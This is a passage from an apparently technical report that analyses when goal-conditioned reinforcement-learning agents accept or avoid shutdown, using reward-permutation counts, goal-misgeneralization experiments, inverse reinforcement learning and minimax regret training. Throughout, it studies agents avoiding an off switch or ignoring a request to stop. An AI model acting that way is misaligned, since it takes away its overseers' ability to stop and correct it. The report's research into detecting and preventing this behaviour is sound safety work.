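- If both inputs lead the agent to pursue the same outcome, a shared permutation moves the two rewards together. The orbit has four mappings, and in one of them both objectives reward shutdown.
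- If the inputs lead it to pursue different outcomes, a shared permutation keeps them different. The orbit has 12 mappings. Three of them reward shutdown under the first input, three others reward it under the second, and none reward it under both.

| How the rewards vary | Accepts under both | Accepts under exactly one | Accepts under neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently for each input | 1/16 | 6/16 | 9/16 |
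| Together, same outcome | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Together, different outcomes | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In every row, the agent accepts shutdown under each individual input with probability 1/4. The rows differ only in how the two decisions are correlated. If five inputs all lead to the same outcome, the agent accepts shutdown under all five with probability 1/4, which is 256 times the limit for independent swaps.

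The two predictions therefore need assumptions of different strength. The expected share of 3/4 follows if each mapping is as likely as its versions with the same swap applied to every input. The figure of 1/1024 requires each mapping to be as likely as every version in which the swaps differ between inputs. A uniform draw from the full product satisfies both assumptions.

Shared swaps are safe only if they don't change the rewards under the trained inputs. If the shutdown state and the garden also swap rewards under "do the job", the new mapping may no longer fit the agent's behaviour in the workshop. The separation from training is then no longer automatic, and even the bound for a single input requires the new state to be cut off from training in the same way as before.

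### The cost of an unrestricted mapping

The product structure makes the theorem easy to apply to new goal inputs but also has an implausible consequence. Suppose the earlier room of 25 squares also has a shutdown action, and each possible objective rewards exactly one of 26 outcomes: standing on a particular square or being switched off. The agent has trained on 24 goal inputs, each naming a different square, and has always gone to the correct one. Its operators now give it an input naming the last square.

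All 26 objectives are equally common among the compatible mappings, so the agent has a 25/26 chance of avoiding shutdown, about 96%. But it has only a 1/26 chance of going to the square its operators named, even after 24 successes out of 24. If the new input were an instruction to switch itself off, the agent would also have a 1/26 chance of obeying it.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general form of this result. In their example, an unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit these three observations, exactly one in 19 returns 0 for 0, as most people would guess, and every other answer is equally common. Natural selection would not change this. If a population had equal numbers of creatures using each possible function, and only those that returned the right number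 survived each day, the survivors of the first three days would do no better than chance on the fourth.

Such results depend on the uniform distribution. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this point about machine learning in general, and argues that real problems share a lot of structure that neural networks are well suited to exploit. An agent that has learned 24 squares has probably learned something about how inputs correspond to squares.

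Experiments support this. Schaul and colleagues trained a network on goals in three rooms of a maze, and it could guide an agent to goals in the fourth. That would be very unlikely if the mapping were unrestricted. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that follows instructions in video games. The agent completed non-trivial tasks in two games that its developers had kept out of its training, where its predecessor struggled.

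Results for robot arms are more mixed. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of tests that closely match the three kinds of deployment. Each training scene allows several tasks, so a robot can't work out what to do from the scene alone. The new instructions recombine familiar words for things like colour, size and shape, and call for movements the robot already knows. The researchers score whether the robot goes for the right target separately from whether it completes the movement. The table gives the target score for π0.5, the model that performed best overall, averaged over four types of scene.

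| Test | Score with the instruction | Score with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92% | 15% |
| Same instruction, new layout | 56% | 8% |
| New instruction, same layout | 39% | 14% |
| New instruction, new layout | 36% | 12% |

The model's score falls by more than half on new instructions. But it still does much better with them than with no instruction, so it must be getting some information from the words. That would be impossible if the mapping were unrestricted, because a new combination of familiar words would then be no different from an arbitrary new symbol. The comparison with no instruction is only approximate, since a robot that receives an empty instruction does not choose at random among the possible tasks.

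The theorem thus extends most easily to new goal inputs, where the assumption of an unrestricted mapping is least realistic. An agent that follows new inputs better than chance must be generalizing something from its training inputs, and that may include the value it places on being switched off.

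## What if one rule links all the goals?

A trained network uses the same parameters for every goal input, so what it learns from one input can change how it responds to another. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, showed this with an agent that received a single word and had to bump into the matching object in a simulated 3D room. One nonsense word, such as "dax", always went with a black pencil, and the agent never saw a pencil or anything black at other times. The researchers then gave the agent the word "dax" in a room with a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had also learned eight colour words tended to choose the fork, whether or not they had learned eight shape words too. Agents that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words tended to choose the pencil.

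These agents all had the same kind of experience with "dax" itself. If each word had its own unrelated objective, the other words could not have made a difference. Some methods for inferring rewards from behaviour rely on links between objectives. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) infer the mapping from context to reward from an expert's actions, including physicians' recorded treatment of patients with sepsis. Their algorithms also work in contexts that the demonstrations did not cover.

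A more realistic count would therefore include only mappings that follow a common rule. The theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* still applies if each swap of rewards produces a mapping that follows the rule and fits the training. A family of mappings is *closed under relabelling* if swapping the rewards of two states under every goal input at once always produces another member of the family.

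The bound on accepting shutdown still holds in some families but fails in others. The four families below cover agents that ignore the input, pursue a correlated feature, have an objective linear in the input's features, or pursue the named goal together with something else.

### An agent that ignores its input

If the agent ignores its input, h(g) is the same reward function for every g. The family of such mappings is closed under relabelling, because swapping two rewards in the shared function changes every objective in the same way, so the objectives stay identical. So in a new state that is cut off from training, at most 1/(n + 1) of the compatible mappings in each orbit favour shutdown, as before.

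A new goal input no longer makes every state new, because the agent pursues the objective it already had. Its past choices in a familiar room are therefore still evidence about that objective. Its decisions are also identical under different inputs, so an agent that accepts shutdown under one input accepts it under all of them.

Training rules out this family only if different inputs require different behaviour in the same scene. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot model with the instructions hidden and tested it on the four parts of LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. In three of those parts, each scene has only one task.

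| Part of LIBERO | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal (several tasks in one scene) | 97.4% | 9.8% |

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports the same collapse with a different model. On the Goal tasks, that model succeeded about 9% of the time without language, close to the 10% expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random.

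Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the action a reveals about the instruction ℓ to someone who already knows the scene v. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is, given the scene. If every scene has only one task, the right side is 0, and correct behaviour in training is no evidence that the agent used the instruction. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, the right side is about 3.3 bits. *Language2Drive* (2026) therefore recommends training driving models on matched starting scenes where several manoeuvres are feasible, such as passing a car or following it, and only the instruction determines which one is correct.

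The exception is the mapping that gives every state a reward of 0 under every input, which survives any training.

### Colour instead of shape

In the room with the red key, the blue ball and the green box, each input had four possible readings: the intended object, its colour, its shape or its usual place. Choosing a reading separately for each input gave 64 mappings. If the agent reads every input by the same rule, only four remain. Training that leaves only the intended reading of "red key" then also fixes the readings of "blue ball" and "green box".

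This family is not closed under the relabelling used in the theorem. Suppose the agent reads goals by colour, and we swap the reward for standing next to a red ball with the reward for being switched off. The new mapping rewards being off when the input is "red key", which isn't a reading by colour, shape, place or object.

We can swap features instead of states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* does this for Montezuma's Revenge, using a reward that adds up fixed values for the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds. There is a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. If an agent stays in the first room because it values the key more than the sword, swapping the two values makes it leave, provided it is skilled enough to reach the sword. The count then depends on how many features lead the agent out of the room, not directly on the number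 of states.

As in the earlier example, the agent avoids shutdown under all four readings. An exception would be if the off switch had the feature the agent goes by. If the switch were red and nothing else red were in reach, an agent that uses colour might switch itself off when told to fetch the red key.

The correlated feature may also be one that no designer would think to list. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 maze agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. They then offered each agent a green line and a yellow gem. Many chose the line, which looks like a preference for shape, while others chose the gem.

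The researchers traced the difference mainly to how the agents receive images, as separate red, green and blue channels. A yellow object shows up in both the red and the green channel, and an agent can learn to find it in either one. A green line is a good match for an agent that relies on the green channel. This explanation was incomplete, because an agent's preference for green lines over red ones accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choices between a yellow gem and a red line. A count over the four readings would have missed agents that rely on the green channel, because "anything bright in the green channel" isn't one of the four.

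### Objectives that add up

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, distinguish two ways for an agent to handle an unseen task. A network can interpolate between the task descriptions it trained on, or it can exploit structure in the problem itself. A common structure is linearity. Describe each goal input g by a list of numbers x₁(g), x₂(g), …, xₖ(g), and suppose that

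h(g)(s) = w₁(s)x₁(g) + w₂(s)x₂(g) + … + wₖ(s)xₖ(g)

The unknown weights wᵢ(s) determine how much each feature of the input contributes to the reward in state s.

For example, suppose an agent gives an object one point for having the colour named in the input and one point for having the shape. Its objectives then satisfy

h("blue key") = h("red key") + h("blue ball") − h("red ball")

A blue key earns 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 points on the right-hand side, as it should when the input is "blue key". The first three objectives determine the fourth, even if the agent has never received the input "blue key".

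Some evidence suggests that real agents have objectives like this. Brown and Young predicted their maze agents' choices by adding up a value for each colour and shape. A model that also gave values to pairs of features predicted the choices less accurately. Their agents had no goal input, so the finding supports linearity in the features of objects but is not direct evidence about the features of instructions.

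In new states, the linear family keeps the bound for each goal. If a shutdown setting is cut off from training, swapping all k weights of the shutdown state with those of a recurrent state exchanges the two states' rewards under every goal input. The mapping stays linear, and the rewards that matter in training don't change. With n recurrent states that count, at most 1/(n + 1) of the compatible mappings in each orbit therefore favour shutdown under any particular input, whether trained or new. Because the swap affects all inputs together, the much smaller limit for accepting shutdown under several inputs no longer follows.

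The bound can fail completely when an agent is given a new goal in a familiar state. Suppose that during training an agent often stood in a hallway where it could shut down or settle in a garden forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, settling in the garden is worth ten times the garden's reward. The agent shut down both when told "be quiet" and when told "save power", so under both inputs the reward for being off must be at least ten times the reward for the garden.

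Now the agent receives a new input, "be quiet and save power", whose features are the sum of the two old inputs' features. The objective for this input is the sum of the two old objectives, so the reward for being off is again at least ten times the reward for the garden, and shutdown is optimal under every compatible mapping. If the objective for the new input were unrestricted, at most half of the mappings in each orbit would favour shutdown.

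The same argument can show that avoidance is certain. If the agent chose the garden both when told "water the plants" and when told "watch the gate", it will never strictly prefer shutdown when told to do both.

**Fixed features.** Everything so far assumed that the weights attached to each state are unknown. In some systems they are fixed, and the only uncertainty is how an input sets the task. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that learn to act without task rewards and can then take on a new task without further training. Each state has a list of learned features φ(s), each task is a vector z, and the reward is their product, φ(s)·z. The approach builds on *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which shows that such an agent should do well on a new task if the task's vector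 is close to that of one it has already solved.

With fixed features, swapping the rewards of two states can produce a reward function outside the family. Suppose there is a single feature, equal to 1 when the agent is off and 0.5 in each of three rooms where it can stay forever. Every task then rewards being off twice as much as being in a room. With γ = 0.9, staying in a room is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5 times as much as shutting down, so the agent stays on whatever positive-reward task its operators give it. If the feature were 0.05 in the rooms, staying would be worth only half as much as shutting down, and the agent would shut down under all of those tasks. The theorem's limit of 1/4 doesn't apply, because the permuted reward functions are outside the family.

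Richer features reduce the problem. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), methods with predefined features can express only some reward functions, but forward-backward representations, which learn features from the states the agent goes on to visit, can in theory express any reward function. That would include every permuted version of a given reward function.

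Tu and colleagues note that, in practice, the features cannot express many requested rewards. The usual remedy is to pick the task vector with the smallest average squared error over all states. Because ordinary states greatly outnumber those with high rewards, the fit can give the high-reward states values that are too low. A request to be switched off rewards one rare state, so it may be especially prone to this error.

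### The named goal and something else

An agent may also pursue what the input names while keeping some other aim. In this family, the objective has two parts:

h(g)(s) = named(g, s) + r(s)

The first part is 1 if s is the state that g specifies and 0 otherwise. The second part, r(s), is the *residual reward*, which does not depend on the goal input.

Training can leave such a residual. Brown and Young trained some agents to reach one object and then retrained them to reach another. The retrained agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second object did not share them.

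*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that had always found cheese near the top right corner during training. The researchers placed the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes and recorded which way the agent went where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It went to the cheese 71% of the time, and its choices depended partly on how far away the cheese was. The researchers also found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese. By changing a single number in one channel, they could often send the agent to a place they chose. This worked less well for places farther from the path to the top right corner, as if the corner still attracted the agent.

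A fixed sum of two rewards describes this agent only roughly. If the rewards are discounted, the number of steps to the cheese should affect the agent's choice, but the straight-line distance should have no separate effect. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps.

Systems that receive instructions are also subject to conflicting influences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that visual input may influence a robot arm enough to adjust its grasp, but not enough to redirect it once an instruction has sent it towards a familiar place. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) points out that the prompt is never the only influence on a language model's output, because earlier training and higher-level instructions also affect it.

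This family ties each input to one state, so it isn't closed under relabelling. Suppose the input names room A. If we swap the total rewards of room A and the shutdown state, the agent gets the reward of 1 for being off, although the input still names room A. We can swap only the residuals without leaving the family, but then the reward of 1 stays in room A and the swap may not change the agent's decision. The theorem's count still works if the agent can't reach the named state, because then only the residuals affect its choice. Otherwise we have to calculate the result directly.

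### Why the intended mapping also predicts avoidance

Take the earlier shutdown setting with three rooms, A, B and C, where the agent can stay forever, and a discount factor of 0.9. Let each residual reward be between 0 and 1.

Suppose the goal input names room A, which the agent can reach only by staying on. Going there and staying is worth at least 10 × 1 = 10, while shutting down is worth at most 1. The agent therefore avoids shutdown for every possible residual. It would choose shutdown only if the residual for being off were more than 10.

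The agent also avoids shutdown if the residual is 0 everywhere, which is the intended mapping. An agent that pursues exactly what its designers asked for will refuse to shut down here, because shutdown would prevent it from reaching room A. So avoiding shutdown on the way to a goal is not evidence that an agent has learned the wrong goal.

This is an old point in AI safety. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed it up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so he expects machines to protect themselves under almost any definite objective. The theorem about randomly drawn goals shows that they are also likely to avoid shutdown when the objective is unintended and unknown.

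*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an exception. A robot tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the human. Acting at once is then worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. A rational human will allow the action only when it is worth +1, so waiting is worth 1/2 on average, and the robot gains by leaving its off switch working.

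That incentive depends on the human's decision giving the robot information. If the robot is already certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only when the human is perfectly rational. The exception doesn't arise in the shutdown setting, because there is no human to consult and the intended mapping gives the agent a definite objective.

### When the input asks the agent to stop

The prediction changes if the goal is to be switched off. Thorstad replaces the shutdown button of earlier work with the more general idea of a shutdown request, which operators can make in any form. A goal input such as "stop" is one such request, and the agent has it from the start because the goal input stays fixed within an episode.

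Shutting down now earns 1 + r(off), while staying on earns ten times the largest residual among the three rooms. Under the intended mapping, all residuals are 0, so shutting down earns 1, staying on earns 0, and the agent shuts down.

Now suppose that the four residuals are independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. If r(off) is x, the agent stops only if all three rooms have residuals below (1 + x)/10. The probability of this is ((1 + x)/10)³, and averaging over x gives

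(2⁴ − 1)/(4 × 1,000) = 0.00375

The agent shuts down in 0.375% of draws with the request and 0.025% without it, so asking makes shutdown 15 times as likely but still very rare.

The result depends heavily on how large the residuals can be:

| Each residual is uniform between 0 and | The agent stops in |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% of draws |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.375% |

Residuals no larger than 0.1 never prevent the agent from stopping, because staying in a room forever is then worth at most 10 × 0.1 = 1. In general, the safe limit is 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 it falls to 0.01, so a patient agent may ignore the request because of a residual just over a hundredth of the reward for obeying it.

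Training does limit the residual in rooms the agent was trained in. In the room of 25 squares, the agent can start on any square and always walks to the corner its operators named, where the episode ends. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the largest residual on any square is r. Standing on that square forever would give the agent a return of 10r. No square along the way to the corner has a larger residual, so walking there can be optimal only if 10r is at most 1 + r, which means r is at most 1/9.

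If the operators then add an off switch and tell the agent to stop in this room, staying on is worth at most 10/9, while stopping is worth at least 1. The agent could keep running only if the largest residual is between 0.1 and 0.111. In a new room cut off from training, nothing limits the residual. An agent could therefore obey every request to stop in its training room and ignore the same request elsewhere.

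Conitzer considers making shutdown an AI system's main goal, as a safeguard in case the system becomes more capable than its designers expected. A less capable system could not reach the shutdown switch and would work on a secondary task instead. Conitzer warns that training a system to complete every objective it receives could lead it to delay shutdown until it had finished the secondary task. In this report's terms, finishing tasks would be a residual reward that competes with the request to stop.

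### Which goals separate the hypotheses?

Unlike most other goals, those that require the agent to stop can distinguish the intended mapping from most of the alternatives. The table uses the three rooms and γ = 0.9, with all unknown rewards drawn independently and uniformly.

| Mapping | Stays on when told to go to room A | Stops when told to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Always | Always |
| Random objective, unrelated to the input | 99.975% | 0.025% |
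| Named goal plus residuals up to 1 | Always | 0.375% |
| Named goal plus residuals up to 0.1 | Always | Always |

Any two mappings differ by at most one agent in 4,000 when the goal is room A, but the intended mapping and the random objective lead to almost opposite predictions when the goal is to stop. Small residuals remain undetected in both columns.

The test is weaker when the agent has already achieved the goal or can't reach it. The intended mapping then rewards neither choice, so the agent is indifferent and might make either one, while a random objective or a residual would almost always keep it running.

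An agent may keep running when told to stop even if it has no residual reward. Suppose its trainers told it to stop only when it was at its charging dock, and then switched it off. It may have learned that "stop" means "go to the dock", in which case it would look for a dock when told to stop in a new building.

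## Does training on more goals narrow the set of compatible mappings?

Adding goals to training can enlarge or shrink the set of compatible mappings. Each new goal input can be misread in its own ways, and adding it rules out misreadings of other inputs only if the agent has to tell the goals apart.

### Counting the readings

In the room of 25 squares, with an object in each of three corners, an input might refer to the object, its colour, its shape or its usual place. Now suppose the designers put a red ball in the empty corner and also train the agent to fetch it when told "red ball". An agent that went by colour would sometimes fetch the wrong red object, because it would head for the nearer one. An agent that went by shape would confuse the two balls in the same way. These readings remain:

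- "red key": the object, its shape or its place
- "blue ball": the object, its colour or its place
- "green box": all four
- "red ball": the object or its place

If the agent can read each input differently, the number of compatible mappings rises from 64 to 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72. If it reads every input by the same rule, the number falls from four to two.

| Training | Mappings with a separate reading for each input | Mappings with one rule for all inputs |
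|---|---|---|
| Three goals in fixed corners | 64 | 4 |
| Four goals in fixed corners | 72 | 2 |
| Four goals in changing positions | 12 | 1 |

Changing the objects' positions rules out reading any input as a place. "Green box" could still mean the green object, the box, or the object that is both green and a box, because nothing else in the room is green or box-shaped.

None of this training limits the reward for an off switch the agent has never encountered. If that reward can take eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, even the one surviving rule has at least eleven versions. For unrestricted mappings, the limit of 1/(n + 1) on accepting shutdown also stays the same in a new room cut off from training.

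Real agents can also acquire broader objectives as they train on more goals. In the maze experiments by Brown and Young, agents whose two successive goals had more distinct features later pursued more kinds of object. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. An agent may therefore learn little about what is new in a goal that resembles an old one. However, these agents had no signal to distinguish the two objectives.

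### What behaviour leaves open

The four readings are a tiny sample of the reward functions an agent might have. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, and its theory shows how much training could settle in general. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that describes the compatible reward functions exactly. A policy π is optimal if and only if

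Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a once in state s and following π from then on. For a fixed policy, each Q is a weighted sum of the state rewards, so the compatible reward functions are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Observing an agent pursue the same rewards in another environment adds inequalities, which can shrink the set but not enlarge it. A new goal input also adds inequalities, but in an unrestricted mapping they apply only to that goal's own unknown rewards.

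Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. One example is doubling every reward, which Amin and Singh compare to switching between dollars and cents. In an environment that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward also doesn't change the agent's choices.

*Potential-based shaping* is a less obvious case. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state that is 0 in terminal states. For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 1 in a hallway and 0 everywhere else. The agent gains 0.9 when it enters the hallway, loses 0.1 for each further step it stays there, and loses 1 when it leaves. After discounting, these amounts cancel no matter how long the agent stays. Two reward functions that differ only by shaping therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment, including one with an off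 switch.

Adding a constant to every reward can change whether an agent shuts down, because the agent receives the shutdown reward once but the reward for staying on at every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that gets 1 for shutting down and 0 per step in a room where it can stay forever will shut down. Adding 0.2 to both rewards makes shutting down worth 1.2 and staying worth 2, so the agent stays on. Many results in this field show that rewards can be identified "up to a constant", which may not be enough to predict whether an agent will accept shutdown. Training episodes that the agent can choose to end early would help determine the constant.

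Other ambiguities arise because the agent has faced too few situations. In an example by Amin and Singh, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to square x. It might also value square y a little and pass through it whenever doing so doesn't lengthen the path. Moving the walls can show whether it does. If the agent goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, y must have a reward of its own.

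Rewards in states the agent never visits are the hardest to determine. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that an optimal agent's behaviour barely constrains these rewards. The one restriction is that they can't make it worthwhile for the agent to leave the states it does visit. This restriction undermined the shutdown theorem in the workshop example, where the agent's refusal to open a door limited how high the reward of the garden behind it could be.

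### What more environments add

An observer who can design environments freely needs few of them to infer an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh prove that the number grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. The observer first makes the agent choose between pairs of states, eliminating the losers until only the best state remains. The same method finds the worst state. The observer then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 25 states, fewer than 20 environments are enough to find every reward to within 1% of the range.

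Changing the discount factor can also narrow the set of compatible rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an agent that randomises its actions but favours better ones. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. The agent's policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers per state, which leaves n unknowns. Observing the agent under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, typically determines the rewards up to a constant.

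There is a further obstacle to narrowing the set of goal mappings. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) considers environments where one part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else. It proves that the rewards then cannot be identified from any number of environments, even up to a constant. A goal input that stays fixed throughout an episode is a variable of this kind, so each objective can have its own added constant without affecting behaviour in episodes that never end. With m goal inputs, at least m constants remain unknown, and each can affect whether the agent accepts shutdown under the corresponding input.

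Much of the ambiguity can disappear if we assume a common rule. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm's investment decisions that had 400 states and included a productivity level outside the firm's control. Observations from two environments did not identify the rewards. Once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the same observations identified it exactly. Similarly, a goal mapping with a few shared weights could be much easier to identify than one with a separate objective for each input.

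Predicting an agent's behaviour requires less information than identifying its rewards. According to Rolland and colleagues, observations from two environments determine what is optimal in a third if and only if watching the agent in the third would reveal nothing new about its rewards. A new room with an unfamiliar off switch will usually not meet this condition.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a new environment into two parts. One part shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, and more demonstrations in those environments don't reduce it. The researchers tested inferred rewards in 1,000 unseen environments with 20 states each. The worst-case loss was 0.18 after 100 demonstrations in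 a single environment, and about 0.03 when the same number were spread over ten diverse environments.

### Finding a residual reward

Research on repeated tasks comes closest to the problem of finding a residual reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person whose reward in each task is the sum of two parts:

total reward = known task reward + unknown fixed reward

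The fixed part might reflect the person's concern for health or the law. We can apply these results to a goal-conditioned agent by putting the agent in the person's place. The goal its operators name then provides the task reward, and the residual is the unknown part.

If an observer can set the task reward of every state freely, the number of tasks needed to determine the agent's residual rewards to within ε grows with log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. The proof uses a single environment in which the agent can either stay in its current state or move to a reference state worth 0. For example, if a state's residual reward is between 0 and 1 and the agent stays there despite a task reward of −0.5, the residual reward must be at least 0.5. Each task halves the possible range for every state at once, so seven tasks narrow it to less than 0.01.

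Ordinary goal inputs are much less precise, because each names one state and always offers the same reward. An example is the room with three objects, with γ = 0.9 and a residual only on the empty corner square. Standing there forever is worth ten times the residual. If the agent instead walks to the blue ball, four steps away, it earns 0.9³ = 0.729, so the residual can be at most 0.073. Training on the red key, eight steps away, lowers the limit to 0.048. No square is farther away, so another goal would lower the limit only if the agent chose a different route over an equally short one through the corner. Training with the key worth a tenth as much would lower the limit to 0.0048. Varying the reward's size can therefore reveal more about a small residual than adding goals.

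An unreachable goal is the extreme case, because only a residual reward can then guide the agent. In maze experiments, Villin and colleagues' method often chose mazes where the agent could not reach any of its goals. The agent moved at random in these mazes, which showed that it valued all the reachable squares equally. If it had a residual reward on one of those squares, it would have favoured that square.

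The guarantee is weaker if the observer can't choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues count a mistake whenever the policy the observer predicts would earn at least ε less than the best one, and assume that the observer then sees the correct behaviour. With d unknown rewards, their method makes at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes. For 24 unknown rewards and ε = 0.01, this is about 9,100. They also prove that some sequences of tasks cause any method to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × log(1/ε). The limit applies to the total number of mistakes, which can come at any time, so an observer could predict thousands of tasks correctly and still be wrong about the first one that involves an off switch.

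Even an observer who can choose any task rewards can't fully identify an agent's own reward if the environment stays fixed and some states are out of reach. Amin and colleagues note that an observer can learn nothing about a part of the reward that affects all policies equally. For example, an agent confined to one building gets no reward from an off switch in another, whatever it does, so an observer can't learn from its behaviour how much it values that switch.

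### Minimax regret training

Varied training helps most when it includes situations in which the intended goal and other goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls these *distinguishing levels* and shows how ordinary training can fail if they are rare. Let every return lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal can still get the best possible return on the other levels, and falls short by at most 1 on the distinguishing ones. Its average return is therefore at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it can accept this one. The policy may then do very badly after deployment, when distinguishing levels may be common.

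*Regret* is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. In minimax regret training, an adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on distinguishing levels, so an ideal adversary will choose them even if they are rare. If training comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average return will be within ε of the best possible for any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the designers can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there.

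The researchers tested this with a simulated mouse in three gridworlds. In the first, cheese was usually in the corner of a maze, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and keys were scarce in most training levels. With ordinary training on randomly sampled levels, avoiding misgeneralization required about 10% of levels to be distinguishing ones in the first and third gridworlds, and about 1% in the second. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the first gridworld with 1%. The most advanced method, which could edit levels and used the best possible score on each, resisted misgeneralization in all three gridworlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

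Designers usually don't know the best possible score. When the same method estimated it from the highest score the agent had achieved so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the third gridworld. The agent rarely scored high on distinguishing levels by chance there, which made the regret hard to estimate. With no distinguishing levels to start from, the method could succeed only if its edits created them.

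The theorem also covers goal-conditioned agents if each level specifies both a goal input and a layout. An agent that satisfied the theorem would act almost as well as the intended mapping requires for every goal and layout in the training space, but its mapping outside that space would still be uncertain.

An agent can have low regret and still not accept shutdown, since even the intended mapping leads it to avoid an off switch on the way to its goal. The agent would learn to switch itself off on request only if the levels included off switches and a goal input such as "stop". The three gridworlds had no off switch, and the experiments did not test for power-seeking. A misgeneralizing mouse gathered more keys than it needed to open the chests, but this fits a learned preference for keys and is not evidence that it was trying to keep its options open.

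## Does the prediction depend on how states, rewards and shutdown are described?

Changing only the description of an agent's situation can change its estimated chance of accepting shutdown a thousandfold. One example is the earlier setting, with three rooms where the agent can stay forever and a discount factor of 0.9. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent accepts shutdown for 0.025% of goals. This result relies on Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once.

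### How long does being off pay?

Suppose the shutdown state gives its reward on every step forever, as the rooms do. The four states then differ only in name, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent accepts shutdown for 1/4 of goals. If the shutdown state gave its reward for seven steps, the figure would be about 3.5%. The theorem's upper limit of 1/4 holds in all three cases, so the limit is much more stable than the probability.

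Either description can be reasonable, depending on what the agent cares about. An agent that wants a building to be dark may care how long the lights stay off, whether or not the agent is still running. Another may care only about what happens before it stops. Training episodes that end at the goal can't distinguish these agents, because with γ = 0.9 a single reward of 10 has the same value as a reward of 1 at every step forever.

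The choice of description matters most when the goal input is "stop". Earlier, an agent that pursued the named goal plus residual rewards of up to 1 obeyed this request in only 0.375% of draws. If the agent keeps receiving reward forever while off, obeying is worth at least 10 and staying in a room is worth at most 10, so the agent always stops. When told to go to room A, it stays on under either description.

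Being off could also give a reward of 0. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study this case in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the researchers interpret the shortfall as its estimated chance of dying. They prove that such an agent acts as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, although nobody specified that reward.

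### Rewards below zero

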